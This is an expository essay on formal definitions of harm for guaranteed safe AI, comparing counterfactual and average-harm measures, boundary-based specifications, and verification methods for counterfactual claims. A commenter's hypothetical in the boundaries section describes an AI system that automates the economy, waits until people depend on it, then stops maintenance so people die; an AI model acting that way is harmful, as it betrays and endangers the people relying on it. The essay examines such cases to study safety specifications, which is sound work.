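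This makes verification easier. An inspector can usually tell who broke the rules from a full record of positions and speeds, without asking what would have happened otherwise. The exception is the rule about avoiding accidents that someone else is about to cause. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must take evasive action, provided it can avoid the crash without breaching its duties to everyone else. Mobileye's web page *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of veering into the next lane, even across a lane marking, to miss an object. Whether a suitable manoeuvre exists depends on what the other driver will do next. RSS stipulates that the other car will keep accelerating or braking at its current rate, and will stay stopped once braking has brought it to a halt.

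RSS also gives "cause" a special meaning. According to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model*, a car that follows the rules never initiates a dangerous situation and so "will never cause an accident". Yet the rear car in the braking example was one of the causes of the collision in the everyday sense, since the collision would not have happened if the rear car had not been on the road. The proof rules out only collisions that result from the car's own breach of the rules. That may well be the right thing to certify, but passengers who hear "never cause an accident" could easily expect a broader guarantee.

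### Crossing a boundary

Some AI safety researchers hope to find a line that depends less on social convention. Andrew Critch proposes starting from boundaries, by which he means approximate causal separations between regions of a physical or abstract space. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists his examples, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard and a digital firewall. Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. For instance, one can respect a bacterium's membrane without knowing what, if anything, the bacterium wants. Dalrymple has adopted the idea for his safety plan, whose specification would forbid an AI system from violating people's boundaries.

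A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If the blanket is perfect, someone who knows the state of the inside and the blanket can't predict what the inside will do next any better by also looking at the outside. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests measuring violations by infiltration, the amount of information that still gets through the blanket from the outside. A specification could then require infiltration to stay close to zero without mentioning what would otherwise have happened.

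Living things are never sealed, however, and some of what they let in harms them. A commenter on the post points out that a cell usually takes in a virus, much as it does nutrients, and asks what makes only one of these a violation if the definition can't refer to preferences. Humans likewise have to eat, breathe and listen. A workable definition has to distinguish normal crossings of the boundary from abnormal ones.

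In reply to another commenter, Dalrymple defined boundary piercing using two simplified models of a person. The restricted model lets the outside world affect the person only through the usual channels, such as the senses. The permissive model divides up the world in the same way but allows any influence to cross the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the restricted model predict worse, relative to the permissive one, than it would have without the action. Ordinary speech does not pierce the boundary because the restricted model already accounts for it, but a sound loud enough to damage the ear does.

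The word "counterfactually" introduces a comparison with what would have happened without the action, and the restricted model introduces a picture of normal life. Both affect Dalrymple's answers to the commenter's test cases. Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably pierces the boundary, because people can typically walk to the nearby streets. But if the person is already a prisoner, he says, more concrete adds no prediction error. The prisoner, like the patient who arrived with a score of 30, is already below the level that the rule protects.

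Dalrymple says giving someone free food is probably not a violation, as long as they have "the typical amount of control" over whether to accept it. An advertisement might be one, depending on whether it works like typical human interactions. He calls this a weak point of the concept, since the usual patterns in advertising are "already pretty bad". If the baseline is normal interaction, any manipulation people have become used to is acceptable, just as a standard treatment that injures patients is acceptable if the baseline is ordinary medical practice. One remedy he mentions is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all, which would be safe in this respect but would rule out most current uses of AI.

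Some clear harms cross no boundary. Dalrymple thinks that destroying all of a person's food sources without touching the person almost surely doesn't violate the person's boundary. He would therefore add a few positive goals to the specification, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. Other commenters give the example of killing someone's family. One could extend the boundary to cover property and relationships, but the food may belong to a farmer and not to the person who starves, so the extension would have to depend on the law or people's attachments. A researcher could then no longer discover the boundary by measuring flows of information.

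Conversely, some good acts cross boundaries, as when a surgeon cuts through a patient's skin. The compilation reports Dalrymple's view that a boundary-based specification probably could not have an AI prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary. He thinks it could still help against violence and pandemics. The limitation matters less because he wants the specification to prevent catastrophes, not to cover all of medicine. Everyday use would require an exception for consent. When a commenter raised the case of the surgeon, the compilation's author replied that there is no conflict if the patient has agreed, but that consent does not always cancel a violation.

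Consent is hard to define without a counterfactual comparison. A patient's agreement counts for little if the carer obtained it by frightening her with a false diagnosis, and the natural explanation is that she would have refused had she known the truth. Dalrymple's answers also rely on such a comparison. He sees no violation in exploiting habits of choice that are "not counterfactually corrupted", so a verifier would have to know what those habits would have been without the interference.

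The same commenter imagined an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops all maintenance. People die without the system ever touching them. The compilation's author replied that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be theft and so would count as a violation. By this reasoning, whether the system committed a violation depends on what people were entitled to expect from it, and it would have done nothing wrong if it had made no promise.

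## How has comparative harm been defined in mathematics?

In 2022, Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues published rival definitions of comparative harm, both using structural causal models. The definition by Richens and colleagues uses a default action, while the one by Beckers and colleagues uses a default utility. Each team has published objections to the other's definition. The choice between them matters for guaranteed safe AI because the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch is a simplified form of the one by Beckers and colleagues.

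### Shortfall against a default action

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account, but they replace "whatever would have happened otherwise" with the result of a specific default action. Suppose an agent takes action *a* and outcome *y* follows. Leaving out the circumstances of the case, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

The sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have produced, and U is the utility of the person affected. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to *y*\*, given what actually happened. It is computed from the causal model by abduction, action and prediction. The maximum replaces negative differences in utility with zero, so cases where the default would have been worse cannot cancel cases where it would have been better. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.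 The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that comes with the same amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues instead have the agent maximize U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 2, for example, the agent accepts one more unit of harm only if it brings at least three more units of benefit.

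### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 per cent survive. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

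Their causal model gives each patient three independent hidden traits. Half of the patients are robust and would survive the disease untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if he is resistant and not robust, and such a patient would also have died untreated. With no treatment as the default action, the expected harm of treatment 1 is therefore 0.

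The 20 per cent of patients who are allergic to treatment 2 die if they receive it. Half of them are robust and would have lived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves more patients who would otherwise have died, 40 per cent of all patients against 30 per cent for treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which equals the rise in survival from 50 to 80 per cent.

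The figure of 0.1 depends on robustness and allergy being independent. If only patients who were going to die anyway were allergic, treatment 2 would have the same survival rate but cause no harm, so it is unclear whether anyone could learn the true figure from data.

Any positive harm aversion λ makes the agent choose treatment 1, which scores 0.8, over treatment 2, which scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. If only 10 per cent of patients were allergic, treatment 2 would save 90 per cent with an expected harm of 0.05. The agent would then prefer treatment 2 only if λ was below 2.

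Harm aversion also differs from ordinary caution about risk. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the $10 trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It treats market swings as effects of its own actions and, if cautious enough, cancels the investment. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the $10 trade when harm is measured against the default of leaving Alice's original investment in place.

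### Objectives based only on outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that engineers cannot get the same behaviour in every environment simply by penalizing deaths under treatment 2 more than deaths under treatment 1. Their theorem covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including the reward functions of standard machine learning and ratings by human reviewers. For every such objective, some change in the environment will make maximizing it lead to a needlessly harmful action, even if engineers retrain the system after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.

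An objective based on outcomes can favour the more harmful of two treatments, as an example with two hospitals shows. At both hospitals, half of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with either treatment A or treatment B. B has an expected harm of 0.1 at both. At the northern hospital, A fails only patients who would have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. At the southern hospital, A kills only patients who would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2. The right choice is therefore A in the north and B in the south. But each treatment has the same outcome statistics at both hospitals, so an objective based on outcomes must rank the two treatments the same way at both, and whichever it favours will be the wrong choice at one of them.

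The theorem needs at least three actions, one of them the default, and their utilities must overlap, meaning that the worst outcome of any action is worse than the best outcome of any other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would violate this condition, but such preferences are rare. The framework also assumes a single decision and no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

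The result establishes only that a damaging change exists, not how likely one is, and it defines harm relative to a default action that somebody has chosen. Richens and colleagues also prove that maximizing U − λh never selects a needlessly harmful action in any environment. But an agent needs the correct causal model of its environment to benefit from this, and it could not tell from outcome statistics alone whether it was in the north or the south.

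### How much aripiprazole?

Richens and colleagues applied their definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to data from randomized trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. Patients respond differently in this model, and the differences grow with the dose. The default action is a dose of zero, so the drug harms a patient whose symptoms improve less than they would have without it.

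The dose with the best average effect is 19.3 mg a day. A harm aversion of 100 lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near the maximum average effect, a small further improvement brings a lot of extra harm. Richens and colleagues report that a lower dose can cut harm by 90 per cent while reducing the treatment effect by only 2 per cent.

However, the 90 per cent reduction is in a harm that was already very small. With the published parameters, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points. About 0.4 per cent of patients end up worse off than they would have been without the drug. These figures are low partly because the model assumes that other fluctuations in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at any dose, so they cancel out in the comparison. Still, the study shows that the calculation is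 feasible for a kind of model that medical researchers already use, and that it can change a prescription.

### Falling below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues include a default utility in their causal model instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the outcome's utility is below the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

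The definition requires a better alternative, so the carer does not harm a patient whose illness will bring her down to 40 whatever the carer does. Beckers and colleagues give the similar example of a disease for which surgery offers only temporary relief. A successful operation leaves the patient below the default of normal health, but the surgeon has not harmed her because nothing better was possible.

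The definition relies heavily on the word "caused". The simplest test, whether the outcome would have been different without the action, fails when another threat would have done the damage anyway, for example when a drone bombs refugees whom rebels were about to kill. Beckers and colleagues therefore use a definition of actual causation that Joseph Halpern developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. An action, rather than an alternative, caused an outcome if:

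- the action and the outcome both happened;
- switching to the alternative changes the outcome, possibly while some other variables stay frozen at the values they actually had;
- the cause contains no superfluous parts, so that nobody can cite "he pressed the button and wore a hat" when pressing the button was enough.

If no variables are frozen, the middle condition is the ordinary but-for test. Freezing some variables makes it possible to ignore a backup threat that never took effect.

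The paper's main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway eight seconds before a collision. Because the manufacturer's standard allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take control, the system steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. Suppose his utility is 0.5 after hitting the fence, 0 after hitting the car, and 1 if he is unhurt, and the default utility is 1.

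In the manufacturer's model, the system can either steer into the fence or do nothing. Bob's car did not hit the stationary one, so the analysis can hold that fact fixed while changing the action to doing nothing. In this artificial situation, Bob hits neither the fence nor the car, and his utility is 1. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused an injury rather than no injury. Bob's actual utility of 0.5 is also below the default, so the system harmed him.

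The manufacturer will object that doing nothing would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues accommodate this objection with an optional condition for what they call strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome. With nothing held fixed, doing nothing gives Bob a utility of 0, so the system harmed him but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

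Bob replies that if the system had alerted him, he would have swerved around the stationary car and escaped unhurt. If the model includes alerting him as a third action, and if he is right about his driving, the system strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues claim only to state precisely what the dispute is about, not to settle it. But the verdict depends on which actions the model includes as well as on the default, and in this example the manufacturer chose those actions.

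Under the basic definition by Richens and colleagues, whether the system harmed Bob depends on the default action. If the default is to do nothing, the system did him no harm and gave him a benefit of 0.5. If the default is to alert him, and he could have avoided the accident, the harm is 0.5.

### The version for guaranteed safe AI

Appendix A of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Halpern also co-authored, gives a shorter version of this definition. An event causes harm if it causes an outcome with a utility below the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The default utility represents the "expected or 'normal' utility" in the situation and is "given as part of the model".

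The appendix replaces actual causation with the but-for test, while noting that the full definition is more complicated. This changes the result in Bob's case. Without the option of freezing variables, the only comparison in the manufacturer's model is between 0.5 at the fence and 0 in the collision, so the car does not harm Bob under the simplified definition. A verifier could then prove that the car never harms its driver in such emergencies, but the proof would fail if the model included the option of alerting him.

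The default utility is also unusual in a causal model. The rest of the model describes how events follow from one another, which engineers can at least partly check against experience, but no crash data could show that Bob's normal utility is 1 rather than 0.5. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

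### The dispute between the two teams

Beckers and colleagues object that if following clinical guidelines is the default action, a doctor who follows them counts as doing no harm even when the patient has a severe allergic reaction. This is a familiar problem with using ordinary practice as a baseline. Richens and colleagues reply that they never claimed the default was harmless, and that to find out whether the drug hurt this patient, one should use no treatment as the default. The reply is fair, but it leaves the person asking to choose the right comparison.

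The teams also disagree about causation. The basic definition by Richens and colleagues uses the but-for test. Their second version, for cases with a backup threat, follows an action's effects along selected causal paths only. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever selects the paths can choose them to get the verdict they want, and that Richens and colleagues give no principle for selecting them. Richens and colleagues point out that causal researchers already leave such choices to the user when they measure the effect of a treatment.

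Conversely, Richens and colleagues argue that freezing variables produces false findings of harm. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier. The first never fires. If the analysis freezes that fact and then supposes that the officer attempts a rescue, the soldier lives. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. The same step made the car's steering a harm to Bob, but it seemed more reasonable in that case.

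Using a default utility also creates a problem. Suppose Alice steals $50 from Bob, and a colleague who feels sorry for him gives him $50. If the default is what Bob had at first, he ends up no worse off than the default, so the theft counts as harmless. To count the theft as a harm of $50, the default has to be at least $50 more than Bob ever had, and it has to rise with the amount Alice chooses to steal. The basic definition by Richens and colleagues also gives zero harm, because without the theft there would have been no gift. They get $50 only by leaving out the causal path through the colleague.

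The definitions also give different rates of harm for the two treatments. *Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), measures harm as the gap between the actual utility and a reference point, which is either the default utility or the utility of the better outcome that an alternative would have caused, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the measure uses the one that gives the largest harm. By this measure, treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, compared with 0 and 10 per cent under the definition of Richens and colleagues.

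The 16 per cent figure is the share of patients who die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2. Twenty per cent of patients die on treatment 1, and four in five of these are not allergic to treatment 2. The 20 per cent figure for treatment 2 includes every patient it kills. In the model by Richens and colleagues, a fifth of these patients would have died on either treatment, but a definition that goes beyond the but-for test can still count them as harmed.

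Richens and colleagues reply that treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would, and that medical researchers normally measure a drug's harms against a control group. On this view, a patient who would have done better on another drug has missed a benefit rather than been harmed. Beckers and colleagues think it is a mistake to compare each treatment only with no treatment when doctors have all three options. This comes close to using the best alternative as the baseline, capped at the default utility.

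A verifier's choice of definition may depend on how much computation it requires. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, a program has to search through alternative actions and sets of variables to hold fixed, and the search quickly becomes impractical as the model grows. They expect models of harm to be small enough to avoid this problem. Richens and colleagues doubt it, since even their dose model has infinitely many possible doses.

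### Harm to some people or harm on average

Both definitions depend on how particular people would have fared. The alternative is average harm, a fall in the expected outcome of a population. It can be calculated without knowing which patients would have lived under which treatment, but it cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) defend average harm in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* with an invented example about latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

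| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | One sixth die (1), five sixths keep latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), half recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3), one sixth recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between a half and two thirds of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for the same proportion. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between two thirds and five sixths. Suppose a hospital starts with no treatment and adopts each new drug that helps at least as many patients as it harms compared with the current default, then makes that drug the new default. It would switch to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off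 than with no treatment. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so neither switch causes harm on average.

The circle comes from counting how many people gain and lose while ignoring how much. Richens and colleagues weigh each harm by its size. In their framework, benefit minus harm equals the difference in average utility, so comparisons based on it cannot form a circle. A specification that limits the number of people harmed can still produce one, so its default probably should not change with each new version of a system.

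### Where the default comes from

Neither team derives its default from the causal model. Richens and colleagues list it as an input, alongside the model and the utility function, and say that choosing it "falls to the practitioner". In one of their examples, a patient dies without treatment. Given that she died untreated, treatment 1 would have saved her with a probability of 60 per cent. If a doctor was required to give her treatment 1 and did not, that treatment is the default and the harm is 0.6. If a stranger with no duty of care failed to treat her, the default is no treatment and the harm is 0.

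Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general rule for choosing the default utility and regard this flexibility as an advantage. They describe a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Their definition can represent this as a disagreement about the default, but it does not determine who is right.

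More recent definitions also need a baseline from outside the definition itself. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and defines the harm rate as the proportion of people for whom the action that does better on average turns out worse than the other. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of a decision relative to a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome, and evaluates that harm in the AI system's internal model.

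For the hospital patient who ended with a utility of 50, Richens and colleagues' formula gives the same harms as before, 30 compared with ordinary nursing and 40 compared with the best alternative. The measure in *Quantifying Harm* gives 0 for a default utility of 45, 10 for a default of 60, and 30 for a default of 80. For a default of 100 it gives 40 rather than 50, because the carer could not have brought her above 90. The two formulas agree for this patient whenever their users choose matching defaults.

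## Can anyone verify a claim about a world that never happened?

The harm formula of Richens and colleagues depends on how likely it is that a patient who died would have lived under the default action. A verifier can compute this probability from a causal model if the model is small enough. But the patient either received the treatment or did not, so nobody sees both outcomes, and even a correct calculation may rest on a model whose counterfactuals are false for that patient.

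### Two runs side by side

Checking that an AI carer never leaves a patient worse off than the baseline would have means comparing two traces, one from the carer and one from the baseline. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced hyperproperties for such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if each of its traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system has it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets.

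Finkbeiner and Siber (2023) explain in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* that the logics for hyperproperties come from computer security. A typical security policy is that people who see only a program's public outputs should learn nothing about its secret inputs. To find a breach, an inspector needs two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets, and checks whether their public outputs differ.

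"Never worse than the baseline run" has the same form. Write *t* for a run under the AI carer, *t*′ for a run under the baseline, and s(t, k) for the patient's score at step *k* of run *t*. The requirement is that

for every pair of runs t and t′ with the same background conditions, s(t, k) ≥ s(t′, k) at every step k.

The background conditions are everything the carer does not influence, such as the weather and the patient's constitution. If they were not held the same in both cases, the requirement would compare a frail patient under the carer with a robust one under the baseline, and hardly any system could meet it.

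A verifier can often turn such a requirement into an ordinary safety property by running two copies of the model side by side and treating the pair as one system. In the water tank example, suppose the baseline is an idle controller that never opens the valve, and both tanks start at the same level. At each step, the idle tank gains the whole inflow, while the controlled tank gains the inflow minus what its valve lets out. If the controlled level is no higher than the idle level before a step, it is no higher afterwards, so by induction the controlled level never exceeds the idle level.

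This proof holds for any inflow, because the same amount enters both tanks. It holds even in the storm that made the proof about overflow useless. The controlled tank still spills, but the controller meets the requirement because it has not made anything worse.

### Logics of what would have happened

Finkbeiner and Siber's logic builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Roughly, Lewis held that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the closest possible worlds where A happens. In their logic, the worlds are infinite traces, and the user supplies a rule for which traces are closer to the actual one. Under one such rule, a trace is further away than another if it changes every action the other changes and at least one more.

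Their example is an elevator that moves back and forth between the bottom and middle of three floors. "If it had eventually moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top" is true of this run, wherever the two moves occur. "It would have reached the top two steps after the start" should be false, since the two moves could have come later. But Lewis's definition, applied unchanged, makes it true. Lewis assumed that any two worlds can be ranked by closeness, but a trace with a different early action is neither closer nor further than one with a different late action. Under his definition, a claim is then true even if it holds along only one route away from the actual run.

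Finkbeiner and Siber add an operator that requires the claim to hold in every alternative course of events. The specification "without the carer's action, the patient would have been no better off" needs this stricter operator. Otherwise, a manufacturer could satisfy it by picking one alternative in which the patient would have suffered anyway.

Sometimes there is no closest world. Suppose the elevator had eventually gone down and stayed down. For every trace in which it stays down after some number of trips, there is a closer one in which it makes one more trip first. The logic can handle such endless chains of ever-closer traces.

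Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can always decide whether some trace satisfies a given formula, and whether the formula holds on a particular trace that ends in a repeating loop. Both the closeness rule and the system must be expressible in the underlying temporal logic, which covers many systems with finitely many states. As formulas switch more often between "for every" and "there is", the running time outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. Each counterfactual in a formula also adds to the computation the current procedure needs. The logic does not allow one counterfactual inside another. Finkbeiner and Siber suggest simpler fragments of the logic for practical use.

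Working software exists for some narrower questions. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) presents a prototype that finds the causes of timing errors. In its example, two machines must never be in a critical state at the same time, and each stays there for exactly three time units. The first enters after one unit and the second after two, so they overlap. The second machine could have waited for any of infinitely many lengths of time, so the program builds an automaton that contains all the alternative runs and searches it for one without an overlap. It finds one in which the second machine waits longer, so the short wait was a but-for cause. The program also handles backup causes, using a method related to the frozen variables in the definition by Beckers and colleagues.

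Neither of these methods handles probabilities. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) introduces a logic that does. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. With this logic, an engineer can ask how likely the system would have been to meet a requirement if a different policy had taken over *t* steps ago, given what actually happened since. Setting *t* to zero gives a prediction about switching policies now.

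Kazemi and Paoletti tried the logic on a reach-avoid problem, in which a robot on a 4-by-4 grid has ten steps to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. One time in ten, the robot takes a random action instead of the one its policy chose. From runs under a deliberately poor policy, the program estimated how likely the robot would have been to succeed under the best policy. This probability was higher than under the poor policy, and it fell if the best policy took over one step later. The program uses sampling, so its estimates have some statistical error. It excludes counterfactuals within counterfactuals because the number of samples would grow exponentially with the number of levels.

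The sampling needs a structural causal model, but many such models fit the same Markov decision process. Kazemi and Paoletti acknowledge that counterfactual questions about the process therefore have no unique answer. They choose a model in which each possible next state gets a score, the logarithm of its probability plus random noise, and the state with the highest score occurs. To work out what another action would have led to, the program keeps noise that fits the actual events and replaces the probabilities with those for the other action.

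This construction has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome that occurred under one action would also have occurred under another, unless the other action makes some different outcome relatively more likely. The two treatments that each raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent both make death less likely relative to survival, so stability implies that everyone who would live untreated would also live with either treatment. The program would therefore calculate that neither treatment harms anyone, although treatment 2 harms a tenth of all patients in the model by Richens and colleagues.

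### Between 0 and 20 per cent

Without such an assumption, survival rates determine only a range for the harm. Patients fall into four groups, depending on whether they would live with the treatment and whether they would live without it. The table shows the percentage of patients in each group for three populations.

| Group | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 50 | 40 | 30 |
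| Live only if treated | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Live only if untreated | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In all three populations, 50 per cent survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with treatment, so a trial that records only survival cannot distinguish them. The share of patients whom the treatment harms, shown in the third row, cannot exceed 20 per cent, because only 20 per cent of treated patients die. In general, if a share *p* survives with treatment and a share *q* without it, the harmed share lies between max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p). Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive these limits and apply them to a treatment that raises recovery from 21 to 49 per cent. That treatment could harm between 0 and 21 per cent of patients.

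Suppose a specification allows an AI carer to harm at most 5 per cent of patients. Treatment 1 produces population A and treatment 2 produces population B. A cautious verifier must also allow for population C, so it rejects both treatments, even though treatment 1 harms nobody. A verifier that relies on one causal model will accept or reject either treatment depending on which population the model describes.

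More detailed data can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test identifies the robust half of patients, who would all survive untreated. Any robust patient who dies after treatment would have lived without it. A trial would show that all robust patients survive treatment 1 and that 20 per cent of them die on treatment 2, so the harm rates are exactly 0 and 10 per cent of all patients. But a test for resistance to treatment 1 would not help with that treatment. Half of the resistant patients survive with it and half survive without it, and the trial could not show whether these are the same patients.

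Dawid and Senn prove that the range shrinks to a single number only if, in every group the data distinguish, at least one of the two options has a certain outcome. The blood test meets this condition because robust patients are certain to live untreated and the others are certain to die. Such certainty is rare in medicine. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl propose combining trials with records of patients who chose their own treatment, since those choices may reveal something about their health. This can narrow the range too, but Dawid and Senn think the necessary assumptions will almost never hold.

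Mitsch and Platzer's remedy for a bad model, comparing it with the running system, may not expose the error either. Suppose the AI carer gives treatment 2 but its world model describes population A. The model predicts that 80 per cent of patients will survive, and 80 per cent do, so nothing triggers an alarm, even after a million patients. As Dawid and Senn point out, a treatment's effect on an individual stays unknown even after the outcome, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. A monitor that also recorded allergic reactions might do better, but someone would have to understand how the treatment kills before knowing to record them.

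In the confidence calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, a model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Survival records can help to estimate ε for predictions about survival, but they may provide no estimate for the claim that a patient who died would have died anyway.

A similar limit applies to inferring how much harm an AI system believes its decisions cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers a system that correctly predicts the results of each of its possible decisions. Even then, observers can only narrow down this belief from the system's behaviour, because different internal models can produce the same choices.

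### The same weather in both worlds

Some uncertainty affects the actual and imagined worlds alike, and a verifier that doesn't account for this can report harm where there is none. Suppose a patient's score depends on the weather. It is 40 in a heatwave, 60 on a cool day and somewhere in between on other days. The AI carer adjusts the blinds, which has no effect on her. A verifier that bounds her score separately in each world finds that it could be as low as 40 with the carer's action and as high as 60 without it, so it reports a possible loss of 20.

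Let A(w) be her score in weather *w* with the action and B(w) her score without it. The worst loss is the largest value of B(w) − A(w), with the same *w* in both terms, which is 0 here. Subtracting the smallest A from the largest B is a mistake because it can compare a heatwave in one world with a cool day in the other. The result is never less than the worst loss and can be much more. By this calculation, an action that raised her score by 5 in all weathers would appear to risk a loss of 15. Under a limit of 10, the verifier would reject inaction even when inaction is the baseline.

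The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues define make this mistake easy, since they return a set of possible distributions for each state and action without linking one action's results to another's. Kazemi and Paoletti avoid it for the steps that the system has already taken by comparing policies "under the same circumstances". After the record ends, there are no observed events from which to infer the noise, so the program samples new noise.

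It is obvious what the two worlds share in the case of weather, but not in the case of the hidden causes of a patient's survival. The three populations in the table represent different possibilities. In population A, patients' outcomes with and without treatment agree as often as the survival rates allow. In population B the two outcomes are independent, and in population C they disagree as often as possible. The range from 0 to 20 per cent arises because we don't know how the two outcomes are related.

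*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for the range of each counterfactual probability across all causal models that fit a given decision process. Searching those models directly would be infeasible. With ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign a next state to every state-action pair, and the search would have to consider every probability distribution over those assignments.

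In their next paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) also account for error in a model's probabilities, which engineers estimate from limited data. In an example about sepsis, a different dose would have saved the patient according to the estimated probabilities, but not according to others that the data also support. The paper derives bounds that cover both statistical and causal uncertainty, taking care that a single valid model can produce each extreme. If only two outcomes are possible and each has a probability between 40 and 60 per cent, for example, they cannot both have 60. The bounds are exact in all but one case, where they are wider than necessary but still safe.

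However, these bounds also rely on counterfactual stability and on an assumption that seeing an outcome never makes it less likely in the imagined world. Lally and colleagues explain that without these two assumptions the bounds tend to be loose, often running from 0 to 1, and that the looseness builds up over many steps. For the two treatments, stability alone narrows the range from 0–20 per cent to exactly 0, which is wrong for treatment 2.

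### Average harm

Dawid and Senn would abandon individual counterfactuals, and call decisions based on them "dangerously misguided". If patients recover 49 per cent of the time with treatment and 21 per cent without it, a doctor who withholds treatment from some patients for fear of harming them will have fewer recoveries than one who treats everyone. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see that as ethical. They also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. Unless the universe is deterministic, it may be neither true nor false that a particular patient would have lived.

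An alternative is to consider only average harm, which Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud call interventionist harm. A trial can measure it because each average outcome depends on only one treatment. The kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues define is enough to compute it, and a monitor can detect when the predicted averages are wrong. But this definition permits an AI carer to kill some patients as long as it saves more. It also needs a baseline, for which Sarvet and Stensrud use the existing standard of care.

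In their tuberculosis example, a hospital makes two apparently good switches of drug and leaves most patients worse off than with no treatment. The example suggests that better knowledge of counterfactuals would not solve every problem with individual harm. Let *p* be the share of patients who would die untreated and would develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis on strong antibiotics. No trial reveals *p*, but it cannot exceed one sixth, the share who die untreated. Strong antibiotics help the patients counted in *p* and the half whom they cure, a total of ½ + *p*, so they help at least half of all patients whatever *p* is.

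The same calculation favours weak antibiotics over strong ones. The hospital can make both decisions without knowing what would have happened to each patient otherwise. Learning this would not break the circle, except in extreme cases where gains and losses balance exactly.

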